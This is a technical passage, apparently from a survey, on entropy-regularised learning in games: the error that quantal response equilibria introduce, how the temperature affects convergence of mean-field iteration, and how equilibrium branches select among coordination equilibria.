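A small payoff error does not imply a small change in behaviour. If all payoffs in the lopsided game are divided by ten and τ is set to 0.1, the agents play the same policies as in the original game at τ = 1. Row still moves from 0.4 to 0.489, but the sum of gains is only 0.02. The less an action matters to the payoff, the more easily the bonus changes how often the agent takes it. If two actions always have the same payoff, the agent plays them equally often at any positive temperature. No setting of τ would make the agent always take the first action, so a designer who wanted that would need payoffs that favour it.

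The agents' payoffs can also end up far from their equilibrium values, except in two-player zero-sum games, where the payoff at any pair of policies differs from v by no more than the sum of the two gains. Garrido-Merchán points out that in other games, the payoff of an ε-equilibrium may differ from every equilibrium payoff by much more than ε.

A weak version of the prisoner's dilemma makes the difference easy to calculate. Each agent receives 1 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise, plus 0.01 if it defects itself. Defecting is always better by 0.01, so at the only Nash equilibrium both agents defect and earn 0.01. At τ = 0.1, the softmax rule gives defection a probability of only 0.525. Each agent then earns about 0.48, or 48 times its Nash payoff, but neither could gain more than 0.005 by changing its own policy. The error benefits both agents here, but it would leave both worse off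 than at the Nash equilibrium if defecting helped the other agent.

### Equilibria that do not move, and bad actions that remain

A Nash equilibrium does not move only if every agent plays all of its actions with equal probability. If an agent mixes over all its actions at a Nash equilibrium, those actions must have the same expected payoff, so the softmax rule gives them equal probability. If an agent leaves some action out, the equilibrium cannot be a QRE at any positive temperature, because the softmax rule gives every action some probability.

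Ordinary matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors pass this test, but adding one useless action to rock-paper-scissors is enough to move the equilibrium. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and let each player also choose Forfeit, which loses to the other three actions and draws with itself. At a QRE in which rock, paper and scissors are equally likely, each of them is worth exactly 1 more than Forfeit. The softmax rule then gives Forfeit a probability of

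exp(−1/τ) / (3 + exp(−1/τ)).

The probability of forfeiting a round is 11% at τ = 1, 0.2% at τ = 0.2 and about 1 in 66,000 at τ = 0.1. Even 0.2% may matter if a single mistake is serious or irreversible.

The probability of such an action falls exponentially as the temperature drops, whereas the policies' distance from equilibrium in the lopsided game shrinks only in proportion to τ. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves more generally that an action that trails the best one by some gap has a probability of at most exp(−gap/τ). If the QREs approach a Nash equilibrium at which every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use, the total probability of the unused actions therefore vanishes faster than τ. At low temperatures, most of the remaining displacement is then among the actions that the equilibrium uses.

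The condition that unused actions be strictly worse is essential. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each have a safe and a risky action, and both earn 1 unless both take the risk, in which case both earn 0. Because the safe action is never worse and sometimes better, Garrido-Merchán argues that exploration noise drives agents off the risky one, which is true of an agent that always plays its best response to a noisy partner but not of agents that follow the softmax rule. At τ = 0.1, the game has a QRE in which one agent takes the risk with probability 0.48 and the other with probability 0.008. The second agent takes the risk so rarely that the first earns almost as much from the risky action as from the safe one, and lowering the temperature brings the first agent's policy closer to 50/50.

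### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so τ log n is no longer a useful bound. The proof also fails, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be arbitrarily negative. The QRE can still be defined. For two-player zero-sum games, *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) defines it as the equilibrium distribution of the game with an entropy bonus, where each action's density is proportional to exp(Q/τ).

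Nguyen and colleagues calculate how large the error can be in such games. Let d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of dimensions in the two players' actions. For smooth payoffs, and a Nash equilibrium that uses finitely many actions, each at a properly curved peak of the player's expected payoff, the sum of gains is

(d₁ + d₂)τ/2 + a term of order τ².

The factor of one half can be derived in one dimension. Near an agent's best action, its expected payoff falls by about ½cx² at a distance x, where c is the curvature. The density of the agent's actions is then proportional to exp(−cx²/(2τ)), a bell curve with variance τ/c. The average loss is ½c × τ/c = τ/2, so the curvature cancels out. Each further dimension adds another τ/2.

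This can be much smaller than the finite bound. Suppose each player chooses three numbers. If the designer divided each number's range into 100 steps, a player would have a million actions, and the finite bound would be 27.6τ. With smooth payoffs and a low temperature, the sum is only about 3τ.

As the temperature τ falls, the policies converge more slowly than the payoffs. The typical distance from the best action is √(τ/c), so a temperature 100 times lower reduces the payoff loss by a factor of 100 but the spread of actions by only a factor of 10. A flatter payoff peak (smaller c) widens the spread without increasing the payoff loss.

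Nguyen and colleagues also cover rougher payoffs, which may change between two actions by up to L times the distance between them raised to a power α. For actions that wrap around, like angles, they show that the worst-case error is at least of order (d₁ + d₂)τ/α and at most of order (d₁ + d₂)τ log(L/τ)/α. They leave open whether the extra logarithm is necessary.

### Close to which equilibrium?

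These bounds apply to every QRE of a game, and a game that isn't zero-sum may have several. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and nothing if they differ. At τ = 0.1, one QRE has both agents playing A almost all the time. In another, each plays B with probability 0.99995. Neither agent could then gain more than 0.00005 by deviating, far below the bound of 0.069, yet both earn only about half of what they would in the first QRE. Lowering the temperature further would bring the second QRE closer to the Nash equilibrium in which both play B.

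The equilibrium that agents reach can depend on details of exploration that do not appear in the bound. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study agents that play softmax responses to their beliefs about each other. An agent replaces its beliefs when they conflict with what it observes. It also occasionally replaces them at random, and does so more often when its payoff is low. As these random changes become rare, the agents spend most of their time at approximate Nash equilibria. If all agents react to low payoffs in the same way, the process favours equilibria that maximise the payoff of the worst-off agent. If one agent is consistently quicker to explore than the others, the process favours the equilibria that are best for that agent.

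## Large populations: the temperature that guarantees convergence and the error it brings

When thousands of agents learn together, working out each one's response to every other is impractical. A mean-field game replaces the individual opponents with the distribution of the whole population. The simplest method for solving such a game often cycles forever, but adding an entropy bonus makes it converge if the temperature τ is high enough. However, a temperature that guarantees convergence can also move the result far from any equilibrium of the original game.

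### Policies and populations that match

In a mean-field game, all agents face the same rules, and each has its own situation s, such as being healthy or infected. Let μ_t(s) be the share of the population in situation s at time t. A single agent is too small to affect μ, so against a given μ it faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If everyone follows the policy π, the population develops according to

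μ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ μ_t(s) π_t(a|s) p(s′|s, a, μ_t)

where p is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all situations and actions. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) in which π is optimal against μ, and μ is the distribution that π produces. Exploitability is the amount a single agent could gain by changing its policy while μ stays the same.

Fixed-point iteration is an algorithm based on this definition. It starts with a guessed population, computes the best policy against it, computes the population that this policy produces, and repeats with the new population. If the population stops changing, it is part of an equilibrium.

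With a finite number of agents N, a mean-field equilibrium is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove that for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, an agent's possible gain from deviating (the exploitability) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. But the constant multiplying 1/√N can grow exponentially with H if the dynamics amplify small imbalances in the population. The paper also constructs a game with six states and two actions in which exploitability grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This finite-population error adds to any error from the entropy bonus.

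### Best responses that overshoot

Cui and Koeppl show that fixed-point iteration can fail to converge, using a game where many agents choose at once between left and right. If a share x goes left, each agent there receives −x, and each agent on the right receives −2(1−x). The payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, which is the only equilibrium. Suppose the iteration starts from an even split. Left is better, so everyone's best response is to go left. Right is then better, so everyone's next best response is to go right. The iteration keeps alternating between these two extremes and never converges to 2/3.

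The same difficulty arises in almost any mean-field game with finitely many situations and actions. Convergence proofs for fixed-point iteration usually assume that the map from one population to the next is a contraction, which brings any two populations closer together. Cui and Koeppl prove that if the program picks its best responses from a finite set of policies, the map is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in the output can be any number of times larger than the change in the input. This result covers both always taking one best action and splitting ties evenly. Finitely many policies can produce only finitely many populations, so as the input varies smoothly, the output must either stay the same or jump. On either side of a jump, two almost identical populations lead to very different ones. As Cui and Koeppl acknowledge, iteration may still converge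 when the map isn't a contraction, but the usual proof no longer applies.

### How a softmax response removes the jump

With an entropy bonus, agents in the left–right game respond gradually to the difference in payoffs. Left is better than right by 2 − 3x, so the next share on the left is

x′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 3x)/τ)).

This function is never steeper than 0.75/τ, so above τ = 0.75 each round shrinks the difference between any two starting populations by at least a constant factor. The map is therefore a contraction. It has exactly one equilibrium, and repeated rounds converge to it at a geometric rate. Cui and Koeppl's theorem guarantees convergence above τ = 1, and in their runs the iteration converged from about 0.7 upward. By calculation, the equilibrium becomes unstable below τ = 0.73.

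| τ | Share going left at equilibrium | Exploitability | Does the iteration reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.021 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.081 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.123 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.165 | Yes |

For comparison, an even split has an exploitability of 0.25. The game has a much more accurate equilibrium at τ = 0.1, but at that temperature the iteration ends up alternating between nearly everyone on the left and nearly everyone on the right because its steps are too large. If the population moves only 20% of the way to the softmax response in each round, the iteration converges from an even split at τ = 0.1.

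The argument for longer tasks follows the same loop. A change in the population changes the action values by at most a factor K_Q. The softmax rule turns this into a change of policy that is inversely proportional to τ, and the new policy changes the population by at most a further factor K_Ψ. For n actions and a reference policy q, Cui and Koeppl prove that the map is a contraction if

τ > ½ n(n−1) K_Q K_Ψ (q_max/q_min)²

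where q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference policy. The result covers both the maximum-entropy return and the optimal-value softmax. It requires payoffs and dynamics that change smoothly with the population, which rules out majority votes and other sharp thresholds.

This formula is often too pessimistic. With five actions and a uniform reference, the threshold is 10 K_Q K_Ψ, and a reference that gives one of two actions a probability of 90% multiplies the threshold by 81. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper estimate. If no action's value changes by more than δ, the total change in the softmax probabilities is at most δ/τ, however many actions there are. A fixed reference only adds a constant to each action's value, so the estimate also holds for uneven references. The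 threshold therefore need not depend on the number of actions or the unevenness of the reference.

A contraction also rules out multiple equilibria, which is a drawback when the original game has several. Cui and Koeppl mention a herd that must choose one of several hunting grounds. Suppose there are two grounds and an animal's payoff is the share of the herd that goes to the same one. The game then has an equilibrium at each ground, where the whole herd goes there and each animal gets a payoff of 1. Above τ = 0.5, the only equilibrium of the regularised game is an even split, which gives each animal a payoff of 0.5. Its exploitability is zero because no single animal gains by switching when the herd is evenly divided. At lower temperatures there are three equilibria, and which one the iteration reaches depends on the starting population.

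### How large the error can be

The bound from the previous section carries over to mean-field games. At a regularised equilibrium of a task with H steps and n actions per step, a deviating agent can gain at most

τH log n

in the original game. Bounding the effect of the bonus on the old and the new policy separately gives 2τH log n, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. The tighter bound holds for all three entropy objectives.

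Lowering τ thus reduces the possible error in proportion, and Cui and Koeppl prove that the error disappears in the limit of low temperature and many agents. But they guarantee convergence only above a threshold temperature. Whether a temperature can be high enough for convergence and low enough for a small error depends on the game, and their experiments include examples of both outcomes.

In the epidemic game, 60% of the population is infected at first. Over 50 steps, each agent decides whether to go out or keep its distance. Infection lowers an agent's reward by 1 per step, and distancing lowers it by 0.5. A healthy agent that goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share of the population, while distancing prevents infection entirely. Infected agents recover with probability 0.3 per step.

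Neither exact best responses nor fictitious play, an older method that responds to the average of all past rounds, converged in this game. At τ = 0.07, softmax iteration produced a sensible pattern in which healthy agents kept their distance while infections were high, then reached a balance at which the penalty for distancing matched the risk of infection, and stopped distancing just before the end, when a new infection would no longer carry a penalty. Lowering the temperature slowed convergence until the iteration began to cycle. With a uniform reference, the lowest average exploitability at any temperature was about 0.281. That is small for a game in which constant infection would carry a penalty of about 50, and well below the bound, which is 2.4 at τ = 0.07.

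The taxi game was much harder. A fleet of taxis starts between two regions and looks for passengers over 100 steps, with fares of 1 in one region and 1.2 in the other. Crowded tiles cause traffic jams. The game has about 2^27 situations, too many to list, so Cui and Koeppl trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The policy swung from one region to the other, much as in the left–right game, and no temperature gave both convergence and good performance. They blame the uniform reference. Most situations in the taxi game require a specific action, and a taxi that moves at random has an exploitability of about 35. With five actions, the bound on the error is 161τ, which is below 1 only if τ is at most 0.006.

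These runs had noisy estimates and only 15 rounds, because each round required training a network from scratch. In the smaller games, too, Cui and Koeppl needed higher temperatures with neural networks than with exact calculations. The taxi result is therefore evidence against this particular combination of iteration, learning method and reference.

### Updating the reference

If the uniform reference causes the error, one remedy is to replace it. Cui and Koeppl call their version prior descent. They run the iteration at a fixed temperature, make the resulting policy the new reference, and start again. The softmax rule with reference q is

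π(a) ∝ q(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

so if π and q have become equal, every action in use must have the same value. An unused action with a higher value would gain probability at each update and could not stay unused. A reference that has stopped changing is thus an equilibrium of the original game, even though τ never fell.

In the left–right game at τ = 1, the first run ends with 57.1% of agents on the left. Using the resulting policy as the reference for the next run gives 61.1%, and two more updates give 63.4% and 64.7%. Exploitability falls from 0.123 to 0.065, 0.036 and then 0.020, and the temperature stays above the level needed for convergence in every run. Cui and Koeppl's program found the exact equilibrium this way in both the left–right game and an uneven version of rock-paper-scissors.

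In the epidemic game, updating the reference reduced exploitability from 0.281 to about 0.068. A constant temperature did not work there, even if it was high enough for the first run, so Cui and Koeppl raised the temperature τ by a constant factor after each update. As the reference improves, finding a better policy becomes harder, and a higher temperature keeps the new policy close to the old one. The whole game must be solved again for every new reference, and the computation this requires deterred them from trying the method on the taxi game. Some algorithms for two-player games update their reference in a similar way.

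### Games in which crowding lowers payoffs

In some games, the regularised equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature, so there is no need to raise τ to remove competing equilibria. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study monotone games. In these, an agent's movements do not depend on the population, and for any two populations μ and μ′

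Σ [r(s, a, μ) − r(s, a, μ′)] [μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)] ≤ 0

where μ(s, a) is the share of agents that are in situation s and take action a. Roughly, payoffs fall where more agents gather. In the left–right game the sum is −3(x − x′)², so the game is monotone. In the hunting game it is +2(x − x′)², so that game is not.

Monotone games have only one regularised equilibrium. Suppose there were two, π with population μ and π′ with population μ′. Against its own population, each policy does at least as well as the other. Adding these two inequalities cancels the entropy terms, because a policy visits the same situations whatever the others do, and shows that the sum above, added up over all time steps, is at least zero. Monotonicity makes it at most zero, so it is zero, and each policy is also optimal against the other's population. But the entropy bonus leaves only one optimal policy against a given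 population, so π and π′ are the same.

A unique equilibrium helps methods that take smaller steps to converge, but plain iteration can still fail, as it does in the left–right game at τ = 0.1. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* that an idealised, continuous-time form of fictitious play converges in monotone games at any positive temperature. Exploitability in the regularised game falls in proportion to one over the running time.

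Yardim and He use mirror descent, which changes the policy gradually, and allow for agents that are not quite identical. They estimate action values from games played by N agents. The final error in the original game is of order

(ε + α + β + 1/√N)/τ + τ

where ε is the training error, and α and β measure how much the agents differ in their dynamics and payoffs. The last term is the bias from the bonus. All other errors grow as τ falls, because a nearly deterministic softmax rule reacts strongly to small errors in the values. If the bracket adds up to e, the best temperature is of order √e and so is the total error. A designer with e = 0.01 would thus choose τ near 0.1, ignoring constants, and a lower temperature would make the guarantee worse.

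Their experiments also include a version of the taxi game with 1,000 taxis that have slightly different preferences. PPO with one shared policy learned faster and earned more than PPO with a separate policy for each taxi. The comparison uses average payoffs, which don't measure how close the fleet came to an equilibrium.

### The objection to heavy regularisation

Yardim and colleagues are sceptical of contraction-based guarantees outside monotone games. They point out that for stationary games, in which the population distribution stays constant over time, these guarantees need heavy regularisation, which leaves a bias that more training does not remove. Many also assume that the population would settle under any fixed policy, which further restricts them to games with smooth dynamics. Yardim and colleagues also discuss an alternative that avoids the bias but converges only if it starts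 close enough to the solution.

They also prove that solving a mean-field game without extra assumptions is PPAD-complete, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of current algorithms. The problem is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium between two agents with arbitrary payoffs, and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this class of problems. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the result holds even if the population affects only the payoffs, and affects them linearly. A softmax method that converged quickly at every temperature in every game would contradict the conjecture, because lowering the temperature could then make τH log n as small as desired.

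In stationary games where movements depend on the population, finding a distribution that stays constant under a given policy is already PPAD-complete. An entropy bonus cannot help with this, because it only affects the choice of policy. Both results concern the worst case, so they are compatible with the good results in the epidemic game.

### A threshold for tasks without an end

The contraction results for discounted tasks and for tasks with a fixed end depend on the discount factor or the number of steps. Akbaş and colleagues extend them to tasks that continue indefinitely, in which agents maximise their average payoff per step. Three constants describe the game. K limits how strongly the next situation depends on the current situation, the action and the population, and L does the same for payoffs. The third constant, m, is a probability that the next situation is drawn from a common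 distribution regardless of all these factors. The map from one population to the next is a contraction if K < m and

τ > K L (m + K) / (m² (m − K)).

If K is m or larger, the guarantee fails at every temperature, which fits the finding that an entropy bonus cannot make unstable population dynamics stable. The threshold is low when K is small. With L = 1 and m = 0.68, it is 0.793 for K = 0.2 and 0.046 for K = 0.02.

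Akbaş and colleagues test the method on a routing game with the first set of constants. Network users repeatedly choose between a stable route that costs 0.5 and a cheap route that costs 0.2. Users gain 1 per step from a good connection, which the stable route makes more likely. At τ = 2, the iteration converged in 20 rounds. Users with a good connection chose the stable route 47.2% of the time, and users with a bad one chose it 48.1% of the time.

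In the original game, the cheap route is always better, because the stable route costs 0.3 more and the improvement in future connections is worth only about 0.08 to a user with a good connection and 0.16 to a user with a bad one. The entropy bonus therefore raises the use of the stable route from zero to almost half. Akbaş and colleagues report an average payoff of 1.71 per step, but 1.38 of this is the bonus. A single user could increase the remaining 0.32 by about 0.10 by always taking the cheap route. A temperature just above the threshold would not help much, since at τ = 0.8 users would still take the stable route more than 40% of the time.

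The experiment also does not test whether the high temperature was necessary. In this game, congestion lowers the quality of both routes by the same amount, so it never changes which route is better or by how much. The policy is therefore the same for every population, and the iteration would converge at any temperature, even without a bonus. A game in which congestion affected only one route would be a more demanding test.

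Their results on learning from samples don't have this limitation. The guaranteed accuracy of the learned action values does not depend on τ, but the error in the policy can be larger by a factor proportional to 1/τ. In the routing game, increasing the samples per round from 100 to 10,000 reduced the final error in the population from about 0.04 to 0.0037.

Akbaş and colleagues also describe methods that do not require a unique equilibrium. Aydın and colleagues approximate the stationary equilibria of regularised games by solving tasks with a fixed number of steps, under conditions that allow several equilibria. Zeng and colleagues work without regularisation and learn from a single continuous run. Their method also allows several equilibria, but the game must satisfy a structural condition. These approaches rely on assumptions about the game instead of a high temperature, as the results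 for monotone games do.

### When the regularised equilibrium is the goal

When the model describes people, which was the original purpose of QRE, Eich and colleagues treat the distance from a Nash equilibrium as part of the prediction rather than as an error, as the discussion so far has done. They assume that each agent sees the value of every action with some random noise and picks the action that looks best. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the agent's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly, and τ is the scale of the noise. The equilibrium at that temperature is the model's prediction, and lowering τ would make it less realistic if people really are that noisy.

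Such a prediction depends on the choice of objective. Eich and colleagues compare three equilibria, corresponding to the one-step bonus, the optimal-value softmax and the maximum-entropy return. In a multi-round version of rock-paper-scissors, the three gave different policies except at very low and very high temperatures. Only the first two follow from noisy estimates of task payoffs, because the maximum-entropy return also assumes that agents value their own future randomness.

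A modeller of this kind cannot raise the temperature τ to make the iteration converge, because τ has to match how real people behave. Eich and colleagues show that fixed-point iteration converges for all three equilibria at high enough temperatures, but they regard this requirement as a limitation and use fictitious play at lower temperatures. In their experiments, fictitious play reached all three equilibria, including in the epidemic game, where movements depend on the population. Their proof that it converges covers only the maximum-entropy return in monotone games.

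## Why learners that start from random play can stay in a highly random equilibrium

A newly initialised neural network usually gives every action a similar score, so its policy is close to uniform, which is the policy with the highest entropy. Each agent therefore starts learning with partners who act almost at random, and an action that earns a reward only when others also choose it has a low expected return. Without an entropy bonus, a small preference that arises by chance can grow until the agents coordinate on one action. A bonus pushes the policies back towards uniform play, and if this effect is stronger than the growth, the agents stay random even if a much better equilibrium exists at the same temperature.

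### Equilibrium branches

The QREs of a game, plotted against the temperature τ, form curves called equilibrium branches. At very high temperatures there is only one QRE, close to uniform play, so only one branch starts there. In almost every game, this branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium as τ falls to zero, which is the selection result of McKelvey and Palfrey described in the background section. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends this result from the softmax rule to a broad class of smooth response rules that favour better actions and approach best responses as the noise vanishes.

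The other branches matter because they may contain better equilibria. For coordination games with two agents and two actions, *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) proves that the QREs off the main branch come in pairs at almost every temperature. In each pair, the QRE closer to uniform play is unstable and the other is stable. Learning corrects small disturbances at a stable QRE but amplifies them at an unstable one. Noisy learners therefore soon leave an unstable QRE, even though it also satisfies the softmax condition exactly.

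A designer can compute the main branch of a small game directly. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) gives a numerical method for tracing it, which the game theory software Gambit implements. Each step estimates the next point from the slope of the curve, then corrects the estimate with Newton's method. Agents whose temperature falls slowly follow the same curve as long as it remains stable. If the curve turns back towards higher temperatures, the agents can no longer follow it, and they jump to another equilibrium.

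### Ten-way coordination

Suppose each member of a large population chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward equal to the share of the population that chose the same action. The reward is 1 if everyone chooses the same action and 0.1 if everyone chooses uniformly at random. The same equations describe two agents with identical policies who receive a reward of 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise.

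Uniform play is a QRE at every temperature because all ten actions then pay the same. To test its stability, let the share of one action rise slightly, from 0.1 to 0.1(1 + z). The action now pays about 0.1z more than before, which attracts more agents, while the entropy bonus pulls them back with a strength of about τz. The deviation therefore changes at the rate

(0.1 − τ) z.

It shrinks if τ is above 0.1 and grows if τ is below 0.1.

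At a coordinated equilibrium, one action has a large share x and the other nine have (1 − x)/9 each. The softmax rule then requires

log(9x/(1 − x)) = (10x − 1)/(9τ).

Solving for τ and trying all values of x shows that equilibria with a leading action exist only up to τ = 0.219, where that action has a share of 0.73. For τ between 0.1 and 0.219, uniform play and coordination are both stable.

At τ = 0.15, for example, there is a coordinated equilibrium in which 98.8% of the population chooses the same action and the average payoff is 0.98. A population that starts near uniform play stays there, with an average payoff of 0.1. The coordinated equilibrium is better even when the entropy bonus is included (0.99 compared with 0.45). But no agent can bring it about alone, and the first few agents to favour an action gain less in payoff than they lose in entropy bonus. If the other nine actions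 have equal shares, an action's share must exceed about 24% to grow further on its own.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on the number of actions.

| Number of actions | Uniform play is stable above | Coordinated equilibria exist below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.134 |

With two actions, the game is the hunting example from the previous section, and there is no overlap. The coordinated equilibria grow continuously out of uniform play as the temperature falls below 0.5, so learners have no barrier to cross. With a large number of actions n, the first step towards agreement adds to the payoff only in proportion to 1/n, although full agreement still gives a payoff of 1. Tests on a two-action game can therefore miss the problem.

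Random fluctuations can move a small group out of the highly random equilibrium. If agents respond to the actions just played, the share of an action fluctuates by about √(0.09/N) in a population of N, which is 9.5 percentage points for ten agents and 0.95 points for a thousand. At τ = 0.15, the share must rise by 14 points to cross the barrier, so ten agents should cross it soon, but a thousand practically never will.

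Below τ = 0.1, any noise is enough to move learners away from the highly random equilibrium, but they can still take a long time to leave it. In the time units of the background section's log-odds rule, a 1% deviation takes about 92 units to grow a hundredfold at τ = 0.05, and about 460 at τ = 0.09. A designer who stops a run early could mistake this slow escape for a stable equilibrium.

This game is one of the exceptions to McKelvey and Palfrey's result because its perfect symmetry keeps the main branch at uniform play as the temperature falls to zero. If one action has a 10% higher payoff than the others, the branch eventually leads to that action. As the temperature falls, the better action's share rises to only about 15% at τ = 0.153. The branch then turns back toward higher temperatures, and the share in the population jumps to 99%.

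### The stag hunt

Agents that start from uniform play can remain random, as in the ten-way game, or they can reach a predictable but worse equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two agents each choose stag or hare. Stag pays 4 if the other agent also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 3. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria. Against a partner who plays at random, stag pays 2 on average and hare pays 3, so both agents first learn to choose hare.

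If both agents choose stag with probability x, a QRE satisfies

log(x/(1 − x)) = (4x − 3)/τ.

| τ | Stag probability reached from uniform play | Stag probability at the stag equilibrium | Starting probability needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | does not exist | |
| 1 | 0.06 | does not exist | |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | does not exist | |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.972 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.782 |

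The stag equilibrium appears only below τ = 0.279, and by then agents that started from uniform play almost always choose hare. Annealing more slowly does not help, because it makes the agents follow the main branch more closely, and that branch leads to hare.

No QRE has a stag probability between 0.5 and 0.75, because hare has the higher expected payoff in that range and softmax never gives the worse of two actions more than half the probability. The stag equilibria therefore lie on a separate branch that agents cannot reach by gradual changes from uniform play. Leonardos and Piliouras prove a general version for coordination games with two agents and two actions. If both agents prefer the same action against a random partner, the equilibria form two disconnected parts, even if the agents' temperatures differ.

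### Sudden jumps and hysteresis

Between the two thresholds of the ten-way game, the outcome depends on whether the temperature entered that range from above or below, an effect known as hysteresis. If the temperature falls slowly from a high value, the population remains uniform until τ = 0.1, then jumps to near-complete agreement, and its payoff rises from 0.1 to over 0.99. If the temperature then rises again, the agreement lasts until τ = 0.219, where the average payoff is still about 0.54. Slightly above that temperature, the population returns to uniform play.

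Leonardos and Piliouras explain such jumps by describing learning as climbing a surface. Their result covers potential games, in which changes in a single function match each agent's gain from switching strategy, up to a constant factor. All one-shot games with a common payoff belong to this class. Adding each agent's entropy to this function, weighted by that agent's temperature, gives the height of the surface, which increases until learning reaches a set of QREs. At low temperatures the surface can have many peaks, and agents climb the nearest one even if others are higher. Raising the temperature can make a peak merge with a neighbouring saddle point and vanish, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Agents on that peak then move to another.

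In a stag hunt experiment, agents received a payoff of 3 for matching on the riskier action and 1.5 for matching on the safer one. They started near the equilibrium where both choose the riskier action. After their temperatures rose and then returned to zero, they ended at the equilibrium where both choose the safer one. A second experiment used a battle of the sexes, in which both agents want to match but prefer different actions. With the same temperature schedule for the first agent, they reached different equilibria depending on the second agent's schedule.

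These jumps explain the theorem, mentioned in the background section, that temporary exploration can multiply or divide every agent's long-run payoff by any number M. Suppose matching on one action gives each agent a payoff of M, matching on another gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. Agents stuck on the second action switch to the first after enough exploration, so their payoff rises from 1 to M. Now suppose a safe action always gives 1, and a risky one gives M if both agents choose it and −M otherwise. Against a partner who plays at random, the risky action has an expected payoff of 0, so enough exploration makes agents switch to the safe action, and their payoff falls from M to 1. By the theorem, such changes can happen even if only one agent explores.

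In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020) deliberately use a jump to move a population from a worse technology to a better one. The worse technology gives each user a payoff of x − c, where x is the share of the population using it and c is an extra cost. The better one gives 1 − x. Everyone using the worse technology is a stable equilibrium despite the cost, because anyone who switched alone would have nobody to share the new technology with.

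Raising the temperature gradually reduces the share of the worse technology to 69%. Just above a critical temperature, this equilibrium disappears and the share drops to 15%. When the temperature then returns to zero, so does the share. These figures imply a cost of about 0.04 and a critical temperature of about 0.43. A higher cost lowers the critical temperature, to about 0.29 at c = 0.2.

The method provably works from any starting population in this model, and the proof also covers bounded disturbances and payoffs that rise faster than linearly with adoption. A uniform tax on payoffs would have the same effect as a higher temperature, so the planner need not favour either technology. But the method works only if the better technology is also the better choice against an evenly split population. In the stag hunt, where this condition fails, the same pulse would lead away from the better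 equilibrium. The method also lowers payoffs temporarily. With c = 0.04, the average payoff falls from 0.96 to about 0.55 just before the switch and reaches 1 only at the end.

### Which equilibrium the main branch reaches

Economists have looked for a simple rule that predicts which equilibrium lies at the end of the main branch. One candidate is risk dominance. In a coordination game with two agents and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is larger. In the stag hunt, the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

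In symmetric games, where the agents have interchangeable roles, the branch reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy states this more generally for games with two agents and two actions, but Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that the branch need not reach that equilibrium. For example, suppose Row and Column earn nothing unless they match. If both choose A, Row earns 6 and Column 1, and if both choose B, Row earns 4 and Column 2. The two agents' payoffs multiply to 6 for A and 8 for B, so B is risk-dominant, but the main branch leads to A. Against a random partner, Row prefers A by 1 and Column prefers B by only 0.5. As the temperature falls, Row's stronger preference draws Column towards A. At τ = 1.44, Row plays A two thirds of the time and Column plays it half the time.

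Halving Row's payoffs to 3 and 2 leaves B risk-dominant and the Nash equilibria unchanged, but the branch now leads to B. For Row, halving the payoffs has the same effect as doubling the temperature. This fits a theorem of Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, in which one agent's temperature determines the direction of the branch for the other. Rescaling each agent's payoffs separately during training can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach, even if it does not affect their best responses.

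Zhang and Hofbauer found a simple rule for the case where the regulariser is the sum of log π(a) over all actions instead of entropy. The branch then leads to the equilibrium where the sum of the square roots of the two agents' payoffs is larger. In the example, this rule gives A with Row's original payoffs and B when they are halved, the same results as the softmax branch.

*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) proves the rule for two agents with any number of actions, provided that the agents are paid only when their actions match and that one action has the largest sum of square roots. The rule can fail with three agents. If one outcome pays them 16, 1 and 1 and another pays each of them 4.41, the second has the larger sum of square roots, but the branch selects the first. Dong and Zhang state that their analysis gives no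 comparable rule for the softmax. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* characterises which equilibrium the softmax branch selects in coordination games with two actions. For larger games, computing the branch is safer than relying on a formula.

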